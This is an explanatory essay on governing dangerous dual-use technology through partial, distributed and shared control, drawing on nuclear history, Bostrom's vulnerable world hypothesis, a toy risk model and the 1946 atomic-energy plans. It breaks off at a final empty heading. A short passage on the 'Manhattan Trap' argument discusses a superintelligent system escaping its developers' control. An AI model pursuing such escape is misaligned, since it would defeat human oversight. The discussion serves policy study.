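# Partial, distributed and shared control of powerful technology

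## What lies between total control and no control

Partial, distributed and shared control are ways of governing a dangerous but useful technology without giving one authority all the control or leaving the technology to whoever can get it. They are needed when good and bad uses require nearly the same equipment. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a laboratory that studies a virus to make a vaccine has to keep the virus. Since the 1940s, governments, companies and international bodies have set up many such arrangements for nuclear energy, satellites, the internet and biology, and a growing literature now proposes new ones for artificial intelligence (AI).

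### Control and its extremes

Control is the ability to decide who, if anyone, may build or use a technology and for what purpose, and to enforce that decision. Much writing on governance covers only the deciding. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), a paper on AI systems that take actions inside organisations, asks who should have the "decisive right to authorize, delay, escalate, deny" such actions. That right is only half of control, because a ministry that bans a technology but cannot enforce the ban does not control it.

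Engineers use "control" in a narrower sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. This is an operator's control over a machine, whereas political control is over the people and organisations that build and run the machine. A company could have full control of its system while nobody outside the company had any political control over the company.

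Under total control, one authority decides on every dangerous use of a technology and can enforce its decisions everywhere. A full example is hard to find. The United States came close within its own borders with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the federal government ownership of all fissionable material in the country. But the Act had no force abroad, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

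Under no control, anyone who can obtain the technology may build and use it without permission, subject only to ordinary law, such as the law against fraud. Some AI releases come close to this. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) sorts the ways companies release AI, from the "captive platform", where the firm keeps the system and customers use it through the cloud, to full openness, where developers publish it under a permissive licence. BLOOM, a language model from a large research collaboration, is at the open end. The paper also notes that open systems demand very high skill from their users, so in practice only a small group may be able to use them.

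The usual objection to no control is misuse, and the usual objection to total control is tyranny. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on power in the age of AI, raises a problem with each that applies even if everybody means well. It argues that distributed systems cope badly with shocks that hit every part at once, while over-centralised ones have a single point of failure, so a mistake at the centre affects the whole system.

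### Partial, distributed and shared control

Partial control restricts only some inputs, capabilities, uses or users. American rules on "select agents", for example, require a laboratory to register before it may hold any of the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a list, but do not cover most microbiology.

Under distributed control, several independent holders each control part of a technology, and none controls all of it. A holder can be a person, a company, a state or an international body. The internet, for example, consists of tens of thousands of networks. Each network's operator decides which traffic to carry and which other networks to connect to, and no operator can set policy for the others.

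Under shared control, several holders have authority over the same thing and must act together, by agreement, vote or key. In a missile launch centre, for example, two officers must turn their keys together to launch. The general form is a threshold rule, or k-of-n rule, which requires at least k of the n holders to consent before the action can happen. The two keys are a 2-of-2 rule. When k equals n, every holder has a veto, meaning that any one of them can block what all the others want.

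Partial control is about what the restrictions cover, distributed control about how many separate parties hold the technology, and shared control about how those parties' decisions combine. People most often confuse distributed and shared control, though the two fail in opposite ways. If ten states each run their own facility and one turns hostile, it can misuse its facility without the others' consent, and the danger depends on how much damage a tenth of the technology can do. If the ten jointly run one facility and must agree unanimously on each use, a hostile state cannot misuse it alone, but it can block every use, including those the other nine need.

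A single scale from total control to none is inadequate because who sets the rules and how much the rules cover are different questions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working across several organisations, includes one such scale. It has four tiers: singular governance, where one organisation deploys every agent and sets all the rules; federated governance, where several organisations accept a common framework; polycentric governance, where rules emerge from what independent participants choose to adopt; and open environments with no central authority. The scale orders arrangements by who sets the rules but doesn't show how much the rules cover, which could differ enormously between two federations.

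Political scientists faced the same difficulty with treaties and international organisations. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal decided against ranking institutions as "stronger" or "weaker", because a single scale would combine several distinct features. They used five dimensions instead: membership, the scope of issues, the centralisation of tasks, control (by which they chiefly mean voting rules) and flexibility. They hold that centralisation and voting rules generally vary independently. A body can change its voting rules without centralising anything, and collecting everyone's data in one office usually has little effect on who runs the institution.

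Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, is more cautious about mixing. His five dimensions of AI governance overlap with the older list, but he warns that they are "highly entangled" and that some combinations are more workable, or politically more feasible, than others. (He also uses "shared control" for public participation in decisions that companies would otherwise lead, a looser sense than keys and votes.) The two positions are compatible, since any mixture is conceivable even if some are more common in practice. For example, Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note its writer calls rough and informal, reports that in a dataset of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, small organisations and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity.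 This makes sense, since five governments can agree more easily than 150, and states are reluctant to let others outvote them on their own defence.

### Civil nuclear power as a mixture

Civil nuclear power combines all of these forms of control. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and usually to about 90 per cent for bombs. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and which a reprocessing plant can separate out. International concern therefore focuses most on enrichment, reprocessing and the materials they produce, while turbines, electricity sales and the teaching of reactor physics need no such attention. This partial control depends on a chokepoint, which is an input or step that the dangerous use requires and that few parties supply, so that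 restricting it restricts the use.

Control over nuclear power is distributed among the countries that use it. About thirty countries run power reactors. Each licenses and regulates its own, and no world authority decides whether a country may build one.

Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) share control over its nuclear inspectorate, but not over the reactors it inspects. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept safeguards, meaning the accounting, inspection and monitoring that show whether a restricted material or facility is used for its declared purpose. (AI developers use "safeguard" for any measure that protects against harm from a system.) Koremenos and colleagues treat the treaty as an example of a side payment, because states that gave up the weapon were offered peaceful nuclear technology in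 return. According to Forethought, the IAEA's governing board normally decides by majority, but needs two thirds to approve the budget and choose the director general. If inspectors find that material is missing, the agency can report the matter to the UN Security Council, but it cannot seize a plant itself.

Control of nuclear energy is partial in coverage and distributed in operation, with shared control over inspection. Calling it "international control of nuclear energy" would suggest far more international control than exists.

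### The AI terms

An AI model is a computer program that developers train on data instead of writing out rule by rule. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which largely determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and enough processing power, or compute, can run the model. Compute is counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues.

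Compute and model weights pose very different control problems. Large-scale compute requires buildings full of specialised chips, which use enough electricity to be noticed. Weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. It is not necessarily open source, which also requires releasing other components, such as code and documentation, though people disagree about which ones.

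Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence means AI far beyond that. Neither has a settled definition. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists a dozen overlapping terms for advanced AI, including "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "highly capable foundation models". A treaty that took effect "once AGI exists" would need its own test for whether AGI existed yet.

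The table compares five technologies with civil nuclear power. Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international organisation for communications satellites in which the United States had the leading role. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Forethought is the table's source for the voting rules of both.

| Technology | What the control covers | Who holds it | How decisions combine | Where the thing itself is |
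|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's satellites (early years) | One jointly owned system; other satellites stay outside it | Member states, the US foremost | Votes weighted by use; major decisions need the US plus a small further share | In orbit, with ground stations in many countries |
| ITER | The whole machine | The EU, China, India, Russia, the US and others | Votes weighted by contribution; unanimity on the budget, new members and much else | France |
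| Smallpox virus | All known live stocks | The US and Russia, with the World Health Organization | Research needs the organisation's approval | One laboratory in each of the two countries |
| The internet | Mainly names and addresses | Tens of thousands of network operators | Each decides alone, on common technical standards | On every operator's own equipment |
| An open-weight AI model | Little beyond licence terms and ordinary law | Everyone with a copy | Each decides alone | On any sufficiently powerful computer |

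### Authority and possession

The table needs its last column because one party can have the right to decide while another has the physical ability to act. At ITER, the European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and the other members have about 10 per cent each. China's share gives it real legal authority over a machine in Provence, but if the French government closed the site, China would be unable to use the reactor, even with a strong legal claim.

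A state can also possess a weapon without being readily able to use it. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, a large part of its strategic nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily fire the missiles. A designer can deliberately separate possession of an object from the ability to operate it.

One party can decide and another enforce, even when no machine is involved. Koremenos and colleagues point to the World Trade Organization, whose panels judge disputes centrally but leave the injured country to retaliate on its own, within set limits. A small country that wins a case against a large one must therefore rely on the ruling's authority and whatever trade pressure it can apply.

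Control of an AI system depends on who has the model's weights. *Final Authority in AI Governance* considers whether the final say over what an AI system does at work should belong to the company that provides the model or the organisation that uses it. The provider is likely to see a new danger first, while the organisation authorises the system's actions and bears the consequences when they go wrong. The paper favours the organisation. But if the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can switch it off, so the organisation's authority lasts only as long as the service. If the organisation runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer may revoke the licence, but this does not stop the model from running.

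One way to test any arrangement is to ask what happens if a holder refuses and the party with the equipment goes ahead anyway. If the holder withholds launch codes, the missile cannot be launched. Under nuclear inspection, the equipment still works, so protection depends on others noticing in time to respond. The danger is breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks an agreement and acquires the forbidden capability before the others can react. If a file of model weights has leaked, a refusal does not physically prevent anyone who has the file from using it.

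### The order of the choices

Anyone designing such an arrangement must decide how much control there will be, what it covers, who exercises it, under what rule, how it is checked and how long it lasts. Koremenos and colleagues go through much the same sequence with an invented case, international trade in cloned human organs. Governments would first decide whether they need an institution, since national law might be enough. If they do, they would decide whether it should cover only cloned organs or health and trade more widely, and whether to admit only countries with advanced medical industries, given that the excluded countries might undermine the rules. They would then choose between equal and unequal votes, and decide whether a central body should collect data, monitor compliance or even enforce some of the rules. Finally, they would decide how easily members could change the rules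 or opt out. Commodity agreements, for example, typically expire after five to seven years unless the members renegotiate them.

The order matters because early answers limit later ones. If the dangerous part of a technology is a file that anyone can copy, and copies are already abroad, a voting rule over the original achieves little. The choice of who holds control also limits the voting rule. A Forethought discussion of who might run an international AGI project compares the United Nations, a single government, private companies and a coalition of states. A voting rule among states would not apply to a project that one company owns.

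Designers sometimes have to reconsider who shares control after choosing a voting rule, though, because the rule can affect who takes part. States set up the International Seabed Authority to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining before such mining became possible. Its members would not accept votes weighted by economic size or contribution, and Forethought tentatively suggests that this refusal kept the United States from joining.

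## How much control a technology needs

More control over a technology makes it less likely that one of its many users will do great harm with it, but more likely that the controller will. People who favor total control point to how much destruction individuals and rival states could cause, while those who favor little or no control point to how little authorities know and how badly many of them have used their power.

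### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology cannot be un-invented. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black ball more because of luck than wise policy.

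Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history of nuclear physics. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the imaginary history, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could try to keep the method secret, but physicists elsewhere would discover it too. It could ban glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

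Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Three features define the default condition. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime in advance. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Finally, motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

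He describes four kinds of vulnerability, each with an example. (Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into another form.)

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Why it is hard to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Punishment does not deter everyone, so police would have to intercept nearly every attempt |
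| "Safe first strike" | Powerful states can cause devastation and have strong reasons to do it | No authority can make states hold back |
| "Worse global warming" | Very many people gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Some states would leave the costly restraint to others |
| "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment destroys the planet by accident | Even well-coordinated people would go ahead, because they would expect it to be safe |

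Bostrom argues that the only general protection against easy nukes would be "preventive policing", with states monitoring everyone closely enough to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. In a safe first strike the danger comes from states, so preventing one would instead require global governance strong enough to stop any state from using the weapon. Some cases would require both. For example, if one release of an easily made germ could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. He concludes that with both powers the world could survive most vulnerabilities and go on inventing.

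He also imagines an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and an officer decides whether to send the police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Such a system would take years to build, but a laboratory might publish a catastrophic discovery with hardly any warning, so one option he considers is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused.

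Bostrom stops short of recommending surveillance and global governance, though readers have often taken him to be doing so. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason for both measures, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

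He gives some of those other reasons himself. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, or let a majority force its opinions on everyone else. If a bad ideology took hold in a world government, that government might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. Even an unused surveillance system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for someone to switch on. He suggests that designers could reduce this danger with a form of shared control, in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, but he does not claim to know whether it would work.

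Bostrom would start with partial measures. A few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous pathogens, and suppliers could check their customers. He thinks these measures would protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a while. Screening laboratory staff, for example, works while a technique still requires a specialist.

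The argument for total control depends heavily on what the black ball is like. Real nuclear weapons have a chokepoint, unlike easy nukes, whose ingredients are in every home. States have limited the spread of real nuclear weapons to nine countries without putting a camera on everyone. Extreme policing becomes necessary only if people can make the technology from ordinary materials, a few uses would be catastrophic and no defence works. Bostrom gives reasons to fear that such a technology will arrive, but no way to estimate how likely that is.

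### The case for little control

A controller must know which uses are dangerous, and the people who know most about a technology are usually the ones working with it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued more generally in 1945 that knowledge of particular circumstances is scattered among millions of people and no central planner can collect it all. An authority that had to approve every experiment would often know less about an experiment than the people running it. It would also block some useful work by mistake, since nobody can tell at the start where a line of research will lead. This is a good argument against central planning of a technology's beneficial uses, but a weaker one against banning a known danger, because a researcher who understands an experiment perfectly may still give too little weight to the harm it could do to strangers.

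Free innovation also keeps mistakes local. If one country wrongly bans a vaccine technique, others can still develop it. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the law professor Craig Lerner (2018) uses similar reasoning to dispute the common assumption that global threats require global governance. He argues that separate and even competing spheres of control often have substantial advantages, and that nation-states are more accountable than loose international structures. He thinks a global sovereign with modern technology and a mission to save mankind would threaten humanity's future more than separate states do.

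Lerner is right that threats differ. One country could deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf, so asteroid defense does not require a world authority. But competition between states does not help if any one state's failure to prevent a catastrophe can harm the rest. Bostrom compares a state that refused to prevent bioterrorism, even out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He also notes that both superpowers in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

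Another way to avoid central control is to make attacks less effective. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants technology to advance quickly, with tools for defence taking priority over tools for causing harm. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, he connects defence with democracy because he thinks decentralisation discourages people from attacking others. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, reports that his essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive technology.

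Like Buterin, Bostrom wants governments and scientists to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as air filters and outbreak monitoring. But he thinks this fails where attackers have a permanent advantage over defenders, as they may with nuclear weapons. Even a good defence takes time to spread. An attacker has to release a virus only once, while defenders have to get vaccines or masks to most of the world and do it again for each new virus.

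Buterin also relies on more than defence. The news site Coinlive reports that his 2025 post proposes legal liability for people who use, deploy and develop AI, and a mechanism in industrial hardware for a worldwide "soft pause". Somebody would have to control that mechanism, so his proposal is partial control rather than a free market in everything.

### When the controller is the danger

In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, an opinion article about Bostrom's proposal, Max Borders objects that nation-states have committed all the largest mass killings and that nobody can regulate the regulators. He gives no figures, but Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, and Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions. States have also abused the kind of technology they would control. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and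 then ran a huge secret programme to make them. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

This record is strong evidence that governments abuse power, but weaker evidence that power would be safer with individuals, because hardly any individual has ever had the means to kill millions. Bostrom worries about what happens once individuals have those means.

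The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppressive government could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien civilisation to invade Earth, years after Red Guards beat her father to death. If real people respond similarly, a surveillance state might create some of the attackers it is meant to catch, though a novel cannot show how common this is. Bostrom guesses that even halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some of those weapons could be so destructive that a single user would be enough.

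Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" that shows players of strategy games what each invention leads to. Governments could then identify a "black ball" technology and avoid developing it, without watching everyone. He accepts that complete prediction is a long way off but puts the burden of proof on those who call it impossible. Secrecy might be a harder problem than prediction, because a detailed map of undiscovered weapons would help anyone who wanted one. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by spreading dangerous information.

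### Misuse and abuse in numbers

To illustrate how the two dangers trade off, suppose that 10,000 actors are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none does is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90.5 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 9.5 per cent a year, and about 63 per cent over ten years. With only 100 such actors, the annual chance would be about 0.1 per cent. More generally, Bostrom states in a note that as the number of actors who could each take an action independently grows, the probability that someone takes it approaches certainty.

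Now assume that a sole controller has a 1 per cent chance each year of abusing its power on a catastrophic scale, and that this chance falls in proportion to the number of holders because each has a smaller share of the power. The total yearly risk with *n* holders is then roughly 1 per cent divided by *n*, plus *n* times 0.001 per cent.

| Holders | Yearly risk of misuse | Yearly risk of abuse | Total |
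|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 32 | 0.032% | 0.031% | 0.063% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.0001% | 9.5% |

On these assumptions, about 32 holders would be safest, and a single holder would be as dangerous as 1,000 holders. The safest number is the square root of the ratio of the sole controller's chance of abuse to each actor's chance of misuse, which is 1,000 here.

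Under other assumptions, the best number of holders is at one of the extremes. If each actor had a 1 per cent yearly chance of misuse, a single holder would be safest. If the chance were one in ten billion, all 10,000 actors could have the technology. The assumption about abuse matters just as much. If the holders all answered to the same government, adding more of them would not reduce abuse, and each would add a little more risk of misuse. Adding holders would be even worse if each had enough power to dominate the rest. With ten such holders, each with a 1 per cent chance of trying, the yearly risk would be about 9.6 per cent.

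The table also gives all catastrophes equal weight, though a permanent tyranny might be worse than an attack from which the world could recover. If abuse were ten times as bad as misuse, the number of holders with the lowest expected harm would rise from 32 to 100. The average also doesn't show which actors are dangerous. If 9,999 of the 10,000 were harmless and one had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about the same as before, but excluding that one actor would remove all of it. Good background checks could then reduce the risk more than a large cut in the number of holders.

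Nobody has measured these probabilities for any real technology, and the calculation assumes that the number of holders stays fixed. It is useful for showing what someone must believe to prefer one holder, a few dozen or everyone.

### Why a race for monopoly can defeat itself

Even if a single controller would be safest, someone must first gain that control. Bostrom notes that, under his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state racing towards such dominance through artificial superintelligence would put its own survival at risk. The title refers to proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, which a US congressional commission recommended in 2024.

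Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of those who support a race to superintelligence. These are that the first state to build it would gain a military advantage decisive enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Under these assumptions, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps by sabotaging or bombing data centres. Secrecy would not easily solve this problem, because the lead disappears if spies can steal the research, and the rival has more reason to use force if they cannot.

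A state that avoided war might still lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a race makes it more likely. A decisive lead requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Losing control would also have extreme consequences, because the system could by assumption defeat any army. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a successful coup far easier and threaten the democracy the country had joined the race to protect.

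Supporters of racing sometimes reply that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (On the usual way of reading their table, those last two figures are the wrong way round, but their text makes the intended meaning clear.)

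On these figures, if *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Restraint is better once *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections under an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They expect the size of the data centres required to help inspectors somewhat, though they note that smaller or more scattered training runs would be harder to detect.

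The required trust rises quickly if winning the race looks more attractive. If a lone winner got 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other. Above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. So the argument works only on governments that expect victory to be nearly as bad as defeat. A government that was confident of controlling both the AI and the people running it would have no such reason to hold back. Even a frightened government might race. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, a government that saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control by building superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China would build it otherwise, would go ahead.

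Their argument is also more about how a monopoly arises than about monopoly itself. States could create a single controller by agreement, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. That would remove much of the reason for a pre-emptive attack, although power would still be concentrated in a few hands.

### Tests for how much control is enough

The number of actors who can cause harm means little unless we also know how bad one failure would be. Bostrom compares two inventions that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. If the result were one small nuclear device, he thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If it were a germ that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably end within a few years. Criminal hackers are also numerous, and some have held city governments to ransom, but each attack does limited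 damage. Ordinary law and better security are therefore a reasonable response to hackers, while the germ would justify controls on everyone able to make it.

Whether defence keeps up with attack depends on who has the defensive technology and how soon they get it. Reliable vaccines that reached most people within weeks of an outbreak would make wide access to laboratory tools safer, but vaccines available only in a few rich countries would help much less. Some apparently defensive inventions also help attackers. Nuclear-armed submarines discouraged a first strike during the Cold War because an enemy could not expect to destroy them all at once. A technology that made submarines easy to find would look defensive to a country that feared them, but it could make a first strike more tempting for both sides.

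The timing of control should depend on whether people can undo a mistake. Dangerous emissions take years to accumulate, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape punishment. Nobody can recall a published recipe for a pathogen or a widely copied file of model weights, so effective control has to come before release. Experts may also misjudge the danger. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

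It also matters whether the controls themselves can be reversed. A legislature can repeal a licensing rule for DNA synthesis that turns out to be too strict, but a world government with near-perfect surveillance could prevent anyone from organising to repeal anything. When the danger is uncertain, a temporary restriction with a fixed review date is therefore easier to justify than immediate publication or a permanent authority.

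## The 1946 plans for atomic energy as a worked case

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and it offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union replied with a different plan, and more than three years of talks at the United Nations produced no agreement. The plans are a useful case because their designers had to decide what to control, who would control it, how those in control would vote, how to check compliance, and who would give up what first.

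### Why inspection seemed insufficient

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare a policy. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. One was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the consultants' proposal, now usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

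The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the plan most people had in mind at the time, in which countries would promise not to make bombs and international inspectors would check. Because peaceful and military work share most of their steps, a treaty that allowed one and banned the other would depend on each country's good faith. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. Few good scientists would want the job. Inspectors who did no research might also fail to recognise a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

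Barnard and colleagues were more hopeful about controlling the material. As far as anyone knew, a large release of atomic energy required uranium. Thorium could also yield an explosive, but only with the help of uranium. They remarked that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead, much as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example. Because uranium was a chokepoint, they built their plan around it.

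### How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have worked

The plan divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own and run the dangerous ones, which included uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would have to own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world and keep searching for more.

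Countries and companies would do the safe work under licence from the Authority. They could run small research reactors, reactors that made radioactive materials, and power stations. The consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to shift as science advanced, so the Authority would have to keep reviewing it.

The consultants considered power stations safe only because of a technique called denaturing. The Authority would mix another form of the same element into the fuel, so that the fuel still worked in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse this, but thought the effort would be large and easy to detect. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2021), Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea highly speculative and say that history has not borne it out. The power stations left to individual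 countries would therefore have been more dangerous than the plan's designers believed.

International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority were allowed to mine uranium, any national uranium mine would break the rules, and nobody would have to prove what the government intended. Inspectors would still have to look for secret mines and plants, but they would not need to watch every step of a large national industry. The Authority would also do its own research, which would help it attract able scientists and understand new methods before a government could use them to cheat.

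The remaining danger was that a government might seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The plan therefore spread plants among countries in what it called a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain a decisive lead by seizing those within its borders. A seizure would also warn other countries. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports the consultants' estimate that the offender would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a significant threat. One member of the group imagined a ruler of "Ruritania" who sends soldiers to throw out the international staff. In this scenario, the other countries go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft attack the plant first.

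One body would have had legal authority over plants located in many countries. Nothing would have physically stopped a government from taking over a plant, so the plan relied on the year that other countries would have had to respond, and it would have failed if they had not used that time. Acheson described the plan mainly as a warning device.

The balance would also have come late, because all the operating plants were in the United States at first. If the arrangement had collapsed early, the Americans would have kept their advantage. The consultants saw this as a merit, because one of their criteria for any plan was that its failure should leave "any nation such as the United States" relatively secure.

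### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. The version he took to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority but added sanctions, possibly including war, against any country that made a bomb or seized a plant. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to block them.

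He reasoned that a violator might have a bomb before the Council had finished arguing. He put the warning time under the consultants' plan at three months to a year, and he expected the violator to be the Soviet Union or one of its allies. But Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. The proposal also reversed American policy. A year earlier, in the UN Charter negotiations, the United States had strongly supported the veto because it was unwilling to let others send its forces to war without its consent.

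Baruch also weakened the Authority's control over mining. His adviser on mining doubted that anyone could manage all the world's deposits, and mining executives lobbied against international ownership. Baruch proposed "dominion" over raw materials instead of ownership, a vaguer term that let national and private mines continue under supervision. He trusted denaturing less than the consultants did and relied more on licensing and inspection. These changes increased the need for foreign inspectors, which the original plan had tried to reduce and the Soviet government particularly disliked.

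### Who would give up what first

Under both American versions, the United States would give up its bombs last. In a letter attached to the consultants' report, Acheson's committee described a transfer that would begin with raw materials, go on to factories and end with explosives. The committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Vannevar Bush, a committee member who had run American wartime science, argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger, because the United States had sent most of its troops home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

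The Soviet Union, by contrast, would have to reveal something at once, because an early step was a survey of every country's uranium. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have abandoned the process after the survey and lost little.

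Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. A second agreement would then set up a system of control, but the Soviets recognised that nobody could guarantee it would be reached. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. If the second agreement never came, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building some.

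Yet after destroying its bombs, the United States could have built new ones with the fuel, factories and engineers it still had. An American delegate pointed out in a later debate that the real danger lay in the nuclear fuel inside the bombs, and the Soviets agreed that the fuel should not be destroyed. The Soviet sequence thus required more of the United States at the start but still didn't remove the threat to the Soviet Union.

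| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Uranium and thorium, enrichment, plutonium production; licences for safer work | The same, with looser control of mines and stricter licensing | Atomic weapons; peaceful work stays with each country |
| Holder | An international Authority | The same Authority, with national and private mining | Each country, with UN committees under the Security Council |
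| Voting rule | No rule on punishment | No veto over punishment | Veto over all atomic matters |
| Inspection | Mainly of raw materials and suspected secret work | Guaranteed access for the Authority's inspectors | Methods left to a committee; later, periodic visits to declared sites |
| Sequence | Raw materials, then plants, with American bombs last | Much the same, in stages fixed by treaty | Ban and destruction first, control afterwards |

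### How the talks ended

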